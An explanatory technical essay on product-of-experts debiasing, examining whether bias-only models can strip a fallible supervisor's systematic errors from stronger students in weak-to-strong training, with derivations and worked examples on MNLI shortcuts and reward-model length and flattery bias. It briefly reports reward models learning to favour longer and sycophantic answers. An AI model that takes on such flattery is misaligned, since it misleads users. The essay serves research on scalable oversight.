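# Supervisor errors that a bias-only model misses, and whether stronger students learn them

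## How a bias-only model is meant to remove a supervisor's errors

Many machine-learning models learn from labels supplied by a *supervisor*. The supervisor may be a person who marks which of two answers is better, or a smaller model that marks thousands of sentences as true or false. The model in training, called the *student*, adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels. Supervisors make mistakes, and a student that matches the labels closely enough will reproduce those mistakes.

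One way to remove a supervisor's errors comes from research on flawed datasets. Trainers build a deliberately limited model, the *bias-only model*, which can learn little beyond shallow patterns. They train the student in combination with it, so that the student gains little by learning what the bias-only model already predicts, and then discard the bias-only model. If the supervisor's mistakes follow shallow patterns, the student should not learn them. The method may fail for mistakes that follow deeper patterns, which the bias-only model cannot express but a strong student perhaps can.

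### Weak supervisors and strong students

The usual experiment on students that are more capable than their supervisors comes from OpenAI. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in for people supervising models whose work they cannot check, such as a program a million lines long, which they may one day have to do. The researchers take a small model pretrained on a large amount of general text, fine-tune it (train it further) on correct labels, and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to get a ceiling, which is how well the large model can do the task without the supervisor's errors.

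Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and a student trained on the supervisor's labels gets 80%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced all the supervisor's answers would also score 70%, for a PGR of 0. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the gap. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Burns and colleagues call it *weak-to-strong generalization* when a student outperforms the supervisor it learned from.

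How far a student can surpass its supervisor depends largely on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose the 70% supervisor is labeling a task with two possible answers, and every label has a 30% chance of being wrong, whatever the example. The correct answer is then the more likely label for every example, so a student that learns the more likely label learns the truth, given enough data. Now suppose the supervisor instead mislabels every sentence with a double negative and labels all the others correctly. A student that fits these labels perfectly also scores 70%, and more data makes it more confident in the wrong answers.

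The coin's mistakes are random error, while the double-negative mistakes are *systematic error*, meaning error that the input predicts. People make both kinds. A supervising model's labels are a function of the input, so in principle all of its errors are systematic, though in practice it matters how hard that function is to learn. Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as much harder to correct than uniform noise, and they expect that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits those labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly.

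### Shortcuts in language-inference data

Researchers developed bias-only models for a different problem, in natural language inference. The task in that field is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The answer is *entailment* if it does, *contradiction* if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if it does neither.

Most of this work uses MNLI as its training set. Williams, Nangia and Bowman drew it from ten genres of written and spoken English in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). It has about 433,000 examples, 392,702 of them for training. According to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), the three labels are balanced and only five of the genres have training data, so the ordinary test has two versions, a "matched" one from those five genres and a "mismatched" one from the other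 five.

For each premise in MNLI, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one that followed from it, one that might be true and one that could not be true. The quickest way to write the third is to negate something. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than guessing, but it got 53.9% of the matched MNLI test right, against 35.4% for always giving the most common answer. Words like "no", "never" and "nothing" were signs of contradiction.

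These cues were also quite scattered. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI appears in more than 8% of the contradicting hypotheses, and Gururangan and colleagues infer that workers used many different tricks.

Another shortcut relies on word overlap between the two sentences. When every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the MNLI label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training cases that fit this rule and 261 that break it. The 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"), and a model can handle those by adding a rule about negation while keeping the one about overlap.

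To catch models that rely on overlap, McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, from sentence templates. It covers three versions of the shortcut:

- *Lexical overlap*: the premise implies any sentence made of its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: the premise implies any unbroken stretch of its own words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
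- *Constituent*: the premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each version has 10,000 examples. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that did well on MNLI, and on the half where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, most of their scores were below 10%. One of the four was BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million parameters that serves as the student in much of the later work. It scored 0% on pairs whose only difference is that the subject and object are swapped.

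The other test, MNLI-Hard, targets cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues kept only the ordinary test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three models they tried scored 87.6% on the easy part of the matched set and 64.1% on the hard part. MNLI-Hard is a less precise test than HANS because its contents depend on the classifier used to sort the examples, and removing the easy ones can create new cues. For example, if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word "no" becomes a sign of the other two answers.

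These two sets are *out-of-distribution tests*, meaning that the shortcuts in the training data no longer predict the answer. A model that does well on MNLI but badly on these sets has learned the shortcuts.

### Training the student in a product of experts

In 2019 three groups proposed much the same cure. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give the plainest version. They first train a bias-only model on the training labels, restricting it to features they distrust. For the overlap shortcut this was a linear classifier with five inputs, such as whether all of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Then they freeze it and train the student (the "main model", in this literature) on the combined prediction of the two:

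p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the student's list of probabilities over the possible answers, b is the bias-only model's list, and the softmax rescales the result so that it sums to one. In effect the two lists multiply, hence the name *product of experts*, or PoE. The training loss is the usual one, minus the logarithm of the probability that p̂ gives to the label, and only the student's parameters change. At test time the student answers alone. (The formula is exact only if the shortcut features and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, which Clark and colleagues admit is often too strong an assumption.)

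Suppose a hypothesis contains "not" and its label is contradiction. The bias-only model gives contradiction 90% and the other two answers 5% each, while the untrained student gives each answer a third. The product is then 90% for contradiction, and the loss is about 0.11, compared with about 1.10 without the bias-only model. This removes most of what the student could have gained by learning the shortcut "not means contradiction". *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) arrives at the same objective by having the student fit whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains both models at once instead of freezing one.

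Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, worked out what the student feels from each example, in the simple case of a yes-or-no task. Each model then produces a single raw score, or *logit*, which is positive when it leans towards yes. Call the student's m and the bias-only model's w. For an example whose label is yes, the loss is

L = −(m + w) + log(1 + exp(m + w))

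Differentiating with respect to m shows that training pushes the student's score towards the label with strength 1 − σ(m + w), where σ converts a logit into a probability. The bias-only model therefore helps determine how much the student learns from the example. The numbers below come from this formula, for a student that is undecided and for one that already gives the label a probability of 88%.

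| Bias-only model | w | Push on an undecided student (m = 0) | Push on a student that already agrees with the label (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 4 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Certain and wrong | −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

When the bias-only model is certain and right, the student learns almost nothing from the example. When it is uncertain, the student learns as it would in ordinary training. When it is certain and wrong, the training signal is strong and stays strong even after the student gets the answer right, because the student has to outweigh the bias-only model's prediction. These examples teach the student not to rely on the shortcut. In MNLI, they would include a pair that contains "not" but isn't a contradiction.

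Sanh and colleagues also dropped the hand-picked features. They trained a small language model (4 million parameters) on MNLI in the ordinary way and read 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment in 51%, mostly with heavy word overlap. The small model had therefore learned both known shortcuts from ordinary training. With it as the bias-only model, BERT's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the half of HANS where overlap misleads, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other half and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary MNLI. Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose from about 62% to 69%, a modest gain. On MNLI-Hard it barely changed, from 77.0% to 76.5%.

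### From correct labels to a supervisor's labels

All of this work assumed that the labels were correct. The problem with MNLI is its mixture of examples, and Gururangan and colleagues say explicitly that the shortcuts do not make any particular example wrong. A negated hypothesis labeled as a contradiction usually does contradict its premise. Such examples are just too common, so training should push the student to reach correct answers for the right reason.

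Using the method against a supervisor's mistakes is an extension, and it changes what the table means, because the label is now whatever the supervisor said. "Certain and right" means that the bias-only model confidently predicted the supervisor's answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the answer is false, the student feels almost no push towards it, which is how the method is meant to remove the supervisor's errors. But suppose the bias-only model is confident of the true answer, the supervisor gave the false one, and the student is undecided. This is the "certain and wrong" row, and the student is pushed towards the supervisor's mistake with a strength of 0.98, nearly double the 0.50 of ordinary training. The examples that help most when labels are correct can therefore do the most harm when labels are wrong. The formula allows this, but only experiments can show how often it happens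 in practice.

Clark and colleagues could choose features for their bias-only model because earlier work had found which shortcuts fail. Someone with a fallible supervisor may have no list of such shortcuts, and in the cases that worry Burns and colleagues, there are no correct labels to make one from. Burns and colleagues call their setting a particularly difficult debiasing problem because the bias is unknown, whereas most of the literature deals with known biases.

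The closest thing to a test on fallible human labels comes from chatbot training. Developers commonly train a reward model to score answers, using records of which answers people preferred, and then train the chatbot to score well. Reward models tend to favour long answers. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model of 7 billion parameters in a product of experts with a bias-only model of 560 million. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input, to obscure the text's meaning and leave little but its length. They then discarded the small model and trained the chatbot against the large one alone. The large model's scores were more even across short and long answers than those of an ordinary reward model.

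That is encouraging, but it is unclear how much error the method removed, because nobody has the true preferences to compare with. People may like fuller answers, which tend to be longer, and they sometimes ask for them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a later attempt at the same problem, leaves open whether the true correlation between length and preference is zero.

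### The argument that debiasing weakens as students grow

The objection to using bias-only models on a supervisor's labels has four premises and a conclusion. In it, *residual error* means the part of the supervisor's systematic error that the bias-only model does not represent.

1. PoE training removes only the errors that the bias-only model represents.
2. The bias-only model represents only part of the supervisor's systematic error.
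3. A more capable student can learn the residual error.
4. It will learn the residual error rather than the truth.

So debiasing weakens as students grow.

There is some direct support for premise 1, since bias-only models have helped mostly with the biases they were built to target. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with a bias-only model that saw just the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.2% on a version of MNLI-Hard but fell from 61.9% to 60.4% on HANS. A bias-only model built from overlap features raised accuracy by 4.4 points on HANS and only 0.4 on the hard set. Accuracy rose clearly on both test sets only when they used the two bias-only models together.

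He et al. largely accept premise 2 for datasets, writing that their restricted features may not capture all of the bias. A bigger bias-only model would capture more of it, but past some size it also starts to learn the task, and the student then loses the task too.

Premise 3 is about *capability*, meaning what a model can do after pretraining, including what it has learned about its supervisor. A student trained on a great deal of human writing may easily predict human mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this as one reason their own experiments may be too optimistic, since a large model's pretraining data probably contains far less about small models' errors than about people's.

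Premise 4 is the weakest as it stands. A student that can learn a mistake won't necessarily learn it, because the pretraining that makes the supervisor's habits familiar may make the right answer familiar too. The loss favours the supervisor's answer wherever the two differ, yet students in the OpenAI experiments beat their supervisors almost everywhere after ordinary training on the faulty labels. They could not have done so if they had copied everything they were able to copy.

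The natural measure of debiasing is the *debiasing gain*, the rise in a student's accuracy against the truth when it is trained with PoE rather than plainly on the same labels. The premises do not imply that this gain shrinks as students get larger. Suppose a supervisor gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, the bias-only model represents 20 of those mistakes, and PoE training removes exactly those 20. A small student that copies the 20 and 2 of the other 10 under plain training scores 78, or 98 with PoE training. A large student that copies all 30 scores 70, or 90 with PoE training. After debiasing, the large student scores lower than the small one, as the premises predict, but the gain is 20 points for both. For the gain to shrink, something else has to change with size. The larger student might avoid the 20 mistakes without help, or PoE training might make it copy more of the other 10 than plain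 training does.

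## What product-of-experts training leaves in the student

Premise 1 is that PoE training removes only the errors that the bias-only model represents. The experiments so far support this loosely, but the mathematics allows a firmer test. If a student can compute any function of its input and has unlimited labels, the loss determines exactly what it learns. Real students have limits, but the effects of those limits are easier to see once the ideal case is clear.

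### The best possible student

Take a single input x and a task with two answers, yes and no. Suppose that a supervisor who labels x many times would say yes in a fraction q of cases. As before, m is the student's logit, w is the bias-only model's logit, and the combined prediction gives yes a probability of σ(m + w). The average loss on x is then

L = −q log σ(m + w) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m + w))

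Its slope with respect to m is σ(m + w) − q. Training stops moving m when this slope reaches zero, which happens when the combined prediction equals q. Solving for m gives

m* = log(q / (1 − q)) − w

The first term is the supervisor's log-odds on x, so the best student's log-odds are the supervisor's minus the bias-only model's. If there are more than two answers, by the same argument, the best student's score for answer k is log P(k | x) − w_k + c, where P(k | x) is how often the supervisor gives answer k to x. The constant c is the same for every answer and drops out when the scores become probabilities. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) state the same result for most methods of this family in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*.

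For example, suppose the supervisor answers yes to x 80% of the time (log-odds of 1.39). If the bias-only model gives yes a 70% chance (0.85), the student's log-odds are 0.54, or a 63% chance of yes. If the bias-only model gives yes a 90% chance (2.20), the student's log-odds are −0.81, or a 31% chance of yes, so it answers no.

In general, the student's answer differs from the supervisor's usual answer only when the bias-only model is more confident of that answer than the supervisor is. Xiong and colleagues prove this for two answers and use it to explain why debiased models lose accuracy on ordinary tests, where the usual label is right. When the supervisor is fallible, the same condition determines when PoE training corrects a mistake. A crude model can easily be more confident than the supervisor it learned from on individual inputs. For example, a model that sees only an answer's length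 treats all long answers alike, so it can be confident even where the supervisor had other reasons to hesitate.

The formula doesn't include the true answer, so training subtracts whatever the bias-only model predicts, whether it is right or wrong. Where the bias-only model favors neither answer (w = 0), the student gets the supervisor's full log-odds, including any mistakes. The subtraction also depends on the bias-only model's probabilities being accurate, and Xiong and colleagues found that in practice they often aren't.

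### Residual error, random noise and the student's own mistakes

Now split the supervisor's log-odds into two parts. Let t(x) be the pull of the right answer, and let e(x) be the pull of everything else, such as length or flattery. The best student is then

m* = t(x) + [e(x) − w(x)]

The term in brackets is the residual error. Part of it comes from patterns that the bias-only model can't detect, and part can come from patterns that it detects but underweights, which makes the subtraction too small.

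The subtraction can also be too large, which biases the student against the shortcut. Reward models can be overcorrected in a similar way, though through changes to the data instead of PoE. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related biases in every reward model it tested, including some trained on datasets that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This curation could produce the opposite bias, a preference for short wrong answers over correct ones.

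The split between t and e is not always clean. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the right answer from features that are necessary but not sufficient for it. The director's name in a film review is of the first kind, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name does not change whether the review is positive. The word "not" in a hypothesis is of the second kind. A reader must notice it to tell whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts its premise, but many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Answer length may be a bit of both, because adding detail makes an answer longer. A bias-only model that sees length learns its whole association with the labels, and PoE training then subtracts the legitimate part along with the rest.

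Residual error is different from random noise. Noise brings the supervisor's log-odds closer to zero without changing their sign (a 30% chance of error on every label leaves them at 0.85 in favour of the right answer), whereas systematic error can change the sign. In the formal model of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training a strong model on biased weak labels does not give a consistent estimate, meaning one that converges on the truth as the data grow. Mixing in the strong model's original training data does not generally fix this, because that data is biased too. (Students with limited data can also memorize individual noisy labels, but that is a separate problem.)

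The student also makes mistakes of its own, which it would make even with perfect labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, separate these exactly from inherited errors, but only for a student that is linear in the labels and minimizes squared error, such as a single trained layer on top of a frozen model. In their cleanest case, the student's error is the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. It filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student of one group has an error of 3 and the student of the other has an error of 6. The groups differ only in whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction the student can represent.

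So a student's limits raise its minimum error, but they also protect it from errors it can't express. Li and Cai's theorems do not extend to ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, where training on a mixture of labels is not the same as mixing the trained students. The same filtering still appears in the worked example below.

A student's own mistakes are easy to confuse with learned shortcuts. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on MNLI and tested it on pairs with high word overlap where the answer is not entailment. It got 56.2% of such pairs right on HANS and 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI's own test data, while BERT got 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS needs grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the failures on HANS probably come from weak grammar and have little to do with trusting overlap. A debiasing method may therefore have removed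 more of the shortcut than a low HANS score indicates.

### The assumption behind the subtraction

The formula says what the student learns, but it doesn't say that this is what anyone wants the student to learn. Clark and colleagues give an argument that it is, under one assumption. Call the shortcut features u and everything else about the input v. The aim is a student that predicts the label c from v alone. By Bayes' rule,

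p(c | u, v) ∝ p(c | v) · p(u | c, v)

Now assume that u and v are independent given the label, so that once you know the label, the shortcut features say nothing more about the rest of the input. Then p(u | c, v) is just p(u | c), and a second use of Bayes' rule turns this into p(c | u) / p(c), up to a factor that is the same for every label:

p(c | u, v) ∝ p(c | v) · p(c | u) / p(c)

If the evidence from the shortcut and the evidence from everything else add in log-odds, a bias-only model that has learned p(c | u) captures exactly the shortcut's contribution, and subtracting it leaves the rest. Under this assumption, a bias-only model that sees all the misleading features leaves no residual error.

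The last factor, p(c), is the share of each label in the data. Clark and colleagues ignore it in 2019, partly because MNLI's labels are balanced. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) gives it a separate term so that the two models don't both count it. The factor matters when a supervisor approves 90% of inputs, which is a prior log-odds of 2.2 in favour of approval. The bias-only model learns this prior, and the subtraction removes it from the student. That helps if the supervisor is too lenient, but it does harm if 90% of the inputs deserve approval.

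Whether the independence assumption is reasonable depends on which came first, the text or the label. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sorts language tasks this way. In review sentiment, the label comes first because the writer's opinion of the film produces the text. In parsing, the text comes first because a linguist marks the structure of an existing sentence. Some tasks can go either way. If writers state their intent before writing, the intent shapes the text, but if readers guess the intent later, the text shapes the label.

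The hypotheses in MNLI are mostly like the reviews. A crowd worker who has to write a contradiction chooses both "not" and the rest of the sentence because of the label. If the worker makes those choices more or less separately, the shortcut and the rest of the sentence are independent given the label. He et al. assume this independence in their account of dataset bias, which treats the genuine meaning of the sentence pair as an effect of the label. The assumption is only approximate even for MNLI, since a worker who has already contradicted the premise with "not" has less need to change any facts.

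When a supervisor labels inputs that already exist, features that are unrelated overall can become related once the label is known. Suppose a supervisor tends to approve answers that are correct and answers that are long, and that length and correctness are unrelated. Among the approved answers, the short ones will be correct more often than the long ones, because length didn't help them get approved. With two possible labels and features that start out independent, this happens whenever both features affect the label. A correlation between the features could cancel the effect exactly, but there is no reason to expect that when the inputs weren't written with the supervisor's label in mind.

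*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) reaches a related conclusion about models that should ignore some feature, such as length. If the label shaped the text, an ideal model's predictions are independent of length among examples with the same label. If the text shaped the label, and nobody has filtered the data in a way that depends on both text and label, its predictions should be independent of length overall. The two conditions generally can't hold together, and a method that enforces the wrong one may fail or throw away useful information. The paper studies penalties added to the loss, not PoE, but PoE's justification uses the first condition.

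In 2019, Clark and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They added one token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis and another to the end. In 80% of the examples, the final token was "0" and the first token indicated the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the final token was "1" and the first token was random. The bias-only model received only the first token, while the student received the full input, including the final token that marked when the bias-only model was unreliable.

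In the examples ending in "1", the PoE student learned a bias against the answer suggested by the first token, which offset the bias-only model's misplaced confidence in that answer. At test time, without the bias-only model, the student gave that answer an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased student would give it 33%. This follows from the formula, because when the supervisor's label is unrelated to the token but the bias-only model is still confident, subtracting the bias-only model's prediction leaves the student with a bias in the opposite direction.

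To address this, Clark and colleagues let the student scale the bias-only model's contribution up or down for each example, which brought the figure to 34.5%. But the student can set the scale to zero and learn the bias itself, as happened in some of their experiments. They added a penalty to prevent this but chose its strength using the test set, so it's hard to know how well the method would work without a test set to tune on.

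### A worked example with length and tone

Suppose a supervisor marks answers as good or bad. Three features matter: the truth T, the answer's length A and its tone B. Each is +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance. T = +1 means that the answer really is good, A = +1 that it is long and B = +1 that it flatters the reader. The supervisor's log-odds of saying "good" are

1.2T + 1.5A + 1.0B

Length affects the supervisor's label most, but it overrides the truth only in combination with tone. When T = +1, the supervisor leans towards "bad" only if the answer is both short and unflattering (1.2 − 1.5 − 1.0 = −1.3). The case T = −1 is symmetric, so the supervisor's more likely label is right in 75% of cases. Individual labels are right only about 68% of the time because the supervisor sometimes gives the less likely one. The difference is random noise, which an ideal student does not learn.

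A bias-only model that sees only length learns the supervisor's average behaviour over all long answers, which vary in truth and tone. The four combinations of truth and tone have log-odds of 3.7, 1.7, 1.3 and −0.7, or probabilities of 97.6%, 84.6%, 78.6% and 33.2%. These probabilities average 73.5%, a log-odds of 1.02, so the model learns 1.02A instead of 1.5A and underrates the effect of length by about a third. This happens because the independence assumption fails. Among answers marked "good", 83% of the short ones really are good but only 62% of the long ones are, and the two figures would be equal if the assumption held.

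The table gives the logits of two students, one that can't use tone and one that can. The right answer is "good", so a positive logit is correct. The results for T = −1 are the same with the signs reversed.

| Length | Tone | Supervisor, and a plainly trained student that can use tone | Student that can't use tone, plain training | Student that can't use tone, PoE on length | Student that can use tone, PoE on length | Student that can use tone, PoE on length and tone |
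|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3.70 | 2.32 | 1.30 | 2.68 | 1.70 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.70 | 2.32 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.70 | −0.24 | 0.78 | 1.72 | 1.06 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.30 | −0.24 | 0.78 | −0.28 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

For the student that can't use tone, the effect of tone acts as noise. Under plain training, this student learns 1.04T + 1.28A. Length (A) has a larger weight than truth (T), so the student is wrong whenever the two disagree, which is half the time. PoE training reduces the weight on length to 0.26 and leaves the weight on truth at 1.04. Truth now has the larger weight, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

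Under plain training, the student that can use tone copies the supervisor and scores 75%. After PoE training, it computes 1.2T + 0.48A + 1.0B. The last two terms are errors: 0.48A is the third of the length weight that the bias-only model missed, and 1.0B is the full tone weight, which that model couldn't detect. For a good answer that is short and unflattering, the errors add up to −1.48, which outweighs the 1.2 from truth. PoE training lowers the student's probability of "bad" for this answer from 79% to 57%, but the student still gets it wrong, and its accuracy stays at 75%.

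There are two ways to fix this. A bias-only model that sees both length and tone learns 1.18A + 0.82B, which leaves the student with 1.2T + 0.32A + 0.18B and an accuracy of 100%. A bias-only model that still sees only length but gives it its full weight, 1.5A, leaves the student with 1.2T + 1.0B. The student keeps the full tone bias, but its accuracy is again 100% because the truth term outweighs the tone term by 0.2 even when they conflict.

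The second repair is hard to make, because training on length and the supervisor's labels gives 1.02. Letting the student scale the bias-only model, as Clark and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. The right factor is about 1.47, but the student can compensate for any factor and reach the same combined prediction, so the loss can be equally low whatever the factor.

The condition from the ideal case explains all of these results. The supervisor labels short, unflattering good answers "bad" with 79% confidence. The bias-only model that sees only length gives that label with 73% confidence, which is too low to overturn the mistake. The bias-only model that sees both features gives it with 88% confidence, which is high enough.

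The weights in this example are chosen to show the effect, and a modest change removes it. Let tone have a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.0. The supervisor's likelier label is still right in 75% of cases, and a student that can use tone still copies it under plain training. But the bias-only model that sees only length now learns 1.10A, and the student is left with 1.2T + 0.40A + 0.5B. Length and tone together pull 0.90 against a truth of 1.2, so this student also reaches 100%, with a bias-only model that knows nothing about tone. The changeover comes at a tone weight of about 0.76. (The debiasing gain is still smaller for this student, 25 points against 50, but only because it had less to gain.)

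Premise 1 therefore holds for the supervisor's log-odds but not for its mistakes. PoE training leaves the effect of tone unchanged, but a mistake often requires several misleading effects at once, and removing one can be enough to correct it. An error survives when the remaining misleading effects still outweigh the effect of the truth. Whether they do depends on how much the misleading effects overlap and how strongly the supervisor responds to the truth.

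Length and flattery were chosen deliberately. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people who compare chatbot answers tend to choose the longer one and to reward sycophancy. In one study it cites, whether an answer matches the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model with a bias-only model meant to capture length. Nothing in that method would have removed a preference for agreement, except to the extent that agreeable answers are also longer. Nobody seems to have measured whether real supervisors are closer to a tone weight of 1.0 or 0.5.

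### Premise 1 in trained models

The ideal student shows what the loss rewards, but actual students may not reach that ideal. He and colleagues' results on HANS are a fairly direct check, because they trained the same students with different bias-only models. One model used handcrafted features, including the overlap between the two sentences. Another was a BERT that was given only the hypothesis, so it couldn't measure overlap. If premise 1 held strictly, training with this second model would not change a student's reliance on overlap.

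The table shows F1 scores for the non-entailment pairs in HANS, averaged over its three types. F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts one. The decomposable attention model is an older, simpler network that mostly compares individual words and ignores their order.

| Student | Plain training | Hypothesis-only bias model | Handcrafted overlap features |
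|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 0.4 | 5.2 | 40.1 |
| BERT | 6.7 | 48.1 | 57.7 |

For the simpler student, premise 1 is well supported. The bias-only model that could detect overlap made a large difference, and the one that couldn't made very little. BERT, however, improved greatly with a bias-only model that could not detect overlap. On pairs where the hypothesis only reuses the premise's words, it did better with that model (79.8) than with the overlap features (70.9).

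This gain has a few possible explanations. The hypothesis alone may carry traces of overlap, for instance if workers wrote entailed sentences by trimming the premise into something short and general, and a hypothesis-only model would then catch part of the overlap shortcut. Or, as in the example with a lighter tone, removing the influence of one shortcut may have let BERT's own understanding of the sentences decide the rest. He and colleagues suggest that pretraining made BERT more robust. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, because He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes over the data with PoE, whose models converged slowly, but only four without it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also gave BERT a hypothesis-only bias model, and its HANS accuracy fell slightly. The evidence against a strict premise 1 is therefore suggestive, and it comes from one group's training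 setup.

The formula also covers only the student's output, not its internal states. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained simple classifiers to detect shortcut features from the internal states of debiased models. The more strongly training pushed a model away from a bias, the more of that bias its internal states encoded.

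Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could recover a feature from RoBERTa-large's internal states, with higher scores for easier recovery. After PoE training, the score for word overlap rose from 3.5 to 4.2, but the score for a meaningless cue they had planted in the data, a "!!" after the hypothesis, fell from 47.6 to 42.9. Their explanation is that the student needs overlap, in combination with other things, to work out the right answer, whereas "!!" is of no use once it stops predicting the label. The derivation suggests another possible reason for the rise in the overlap score, which is that the student has to recognize the shortcut to cancel it where the bias-only model overshoots.

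Product-of-experts training can change how a student uses a shortcut without making the student forget it. Later fine-tuning on the same supervisor's labels, without a bias-only model, would presumably bring the shortcut back quickly.

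## How much a bias-only model can represent before it removes the task

Premise 2 of the objection is that the bias-only model represents only part of the supervisor's systematic error. A classifier with five overlap features will miss most of this error, while a small language model could learn much of it and a larger one could learn more. But a stronger bias-only model also learns more of the task, which PoE training then subtracts too.

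The ideal student's log-odds are the supervisor's minus the bias-only model's. Suppose a bias-only model learns all of the supervisor's reasons, good and bad, to the same degree, so that its log-odds are s times the supervisor's. The student's log-odds are then (1 − s) times the supervisor's. If s is below 1, the student gives the same answers as the supervisor, including the mistakes, but with less confidence. If s is above 1, because the bias-only model is overconfident, the student gives the opposite answers. A stronger bias-only model therefore helps only if it learns the supervisor's errors more fully than it learns the truth.

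Trainers need some reason to expect a bias-only model to learn misleading patterns and little of the task. Hand-picked features provide one, because people pick them for being misleading. Without such knowledge, trainers usually assume that the misleading patterns are simpler than the task, and that a limited model will therefore learn them and little else.

### Separating simple patterns from complex ones

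In 2020, Clark and colleagues built a method called Mixed Capacity Ensembles on this assumption. *Capacity* is the range of patterns that a model can fit, which depends on its size, architecture and inputs. The method trains a lower-capacity model, with at most half the student's parameters, alongside the student. The training doesn't specify what the bias is. Three parts of it are meant to make the lower-capacity model learn simple patterns and the student learn complex ones.

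In joint training, the bias-only model and the student learn at the same time from their combined prediction, which adds their log-probabilities and a term for how common each label is. Either model could learn simple patterns, but only the student can fit complex ones.

To steer the simple patterns, Clark and colleagues add a small extra loss. The lower-capacity model must also predict the labels on its own, and this counts for a fifth as much as the loss on the combined prediction:

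Loss = L(combined prediction, label) + 0.2 × L(lower-capacity prediction, label)

Both terms fall if the lower-capacity model learns that "not" means contradiction, but only the first falls if the student alone learns it, so training favours putting the pattern in the lower-capacity model.

This is only a tendency, and the student may still learn part of the pattern. The last part of the method pushes the two models towards outputs that are independent given the label. Ordinary PoE assumes this independence, whereas this method tries to enforce it during training by penalizing any duplicated information.

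For each batch of at least 256 examples, the algorithm fits a small logistic regression for each model that predicts the labels from that model's raw scores alone, then adds the two fitted predictions. Suppose the word "not" should shift the log-odds of contradiction by 2, and both models have learned this fully. Each fitted classifier then gives a shift of 2, so the combined prediction shifts by 4, which is far too confident. The classifiers can't compensate by giving smaller shifts, because the algorithm fits each one separately. The loss falls only if one of the models drops the information, and the extra loss makes the total lower when the student is the one that drops it.

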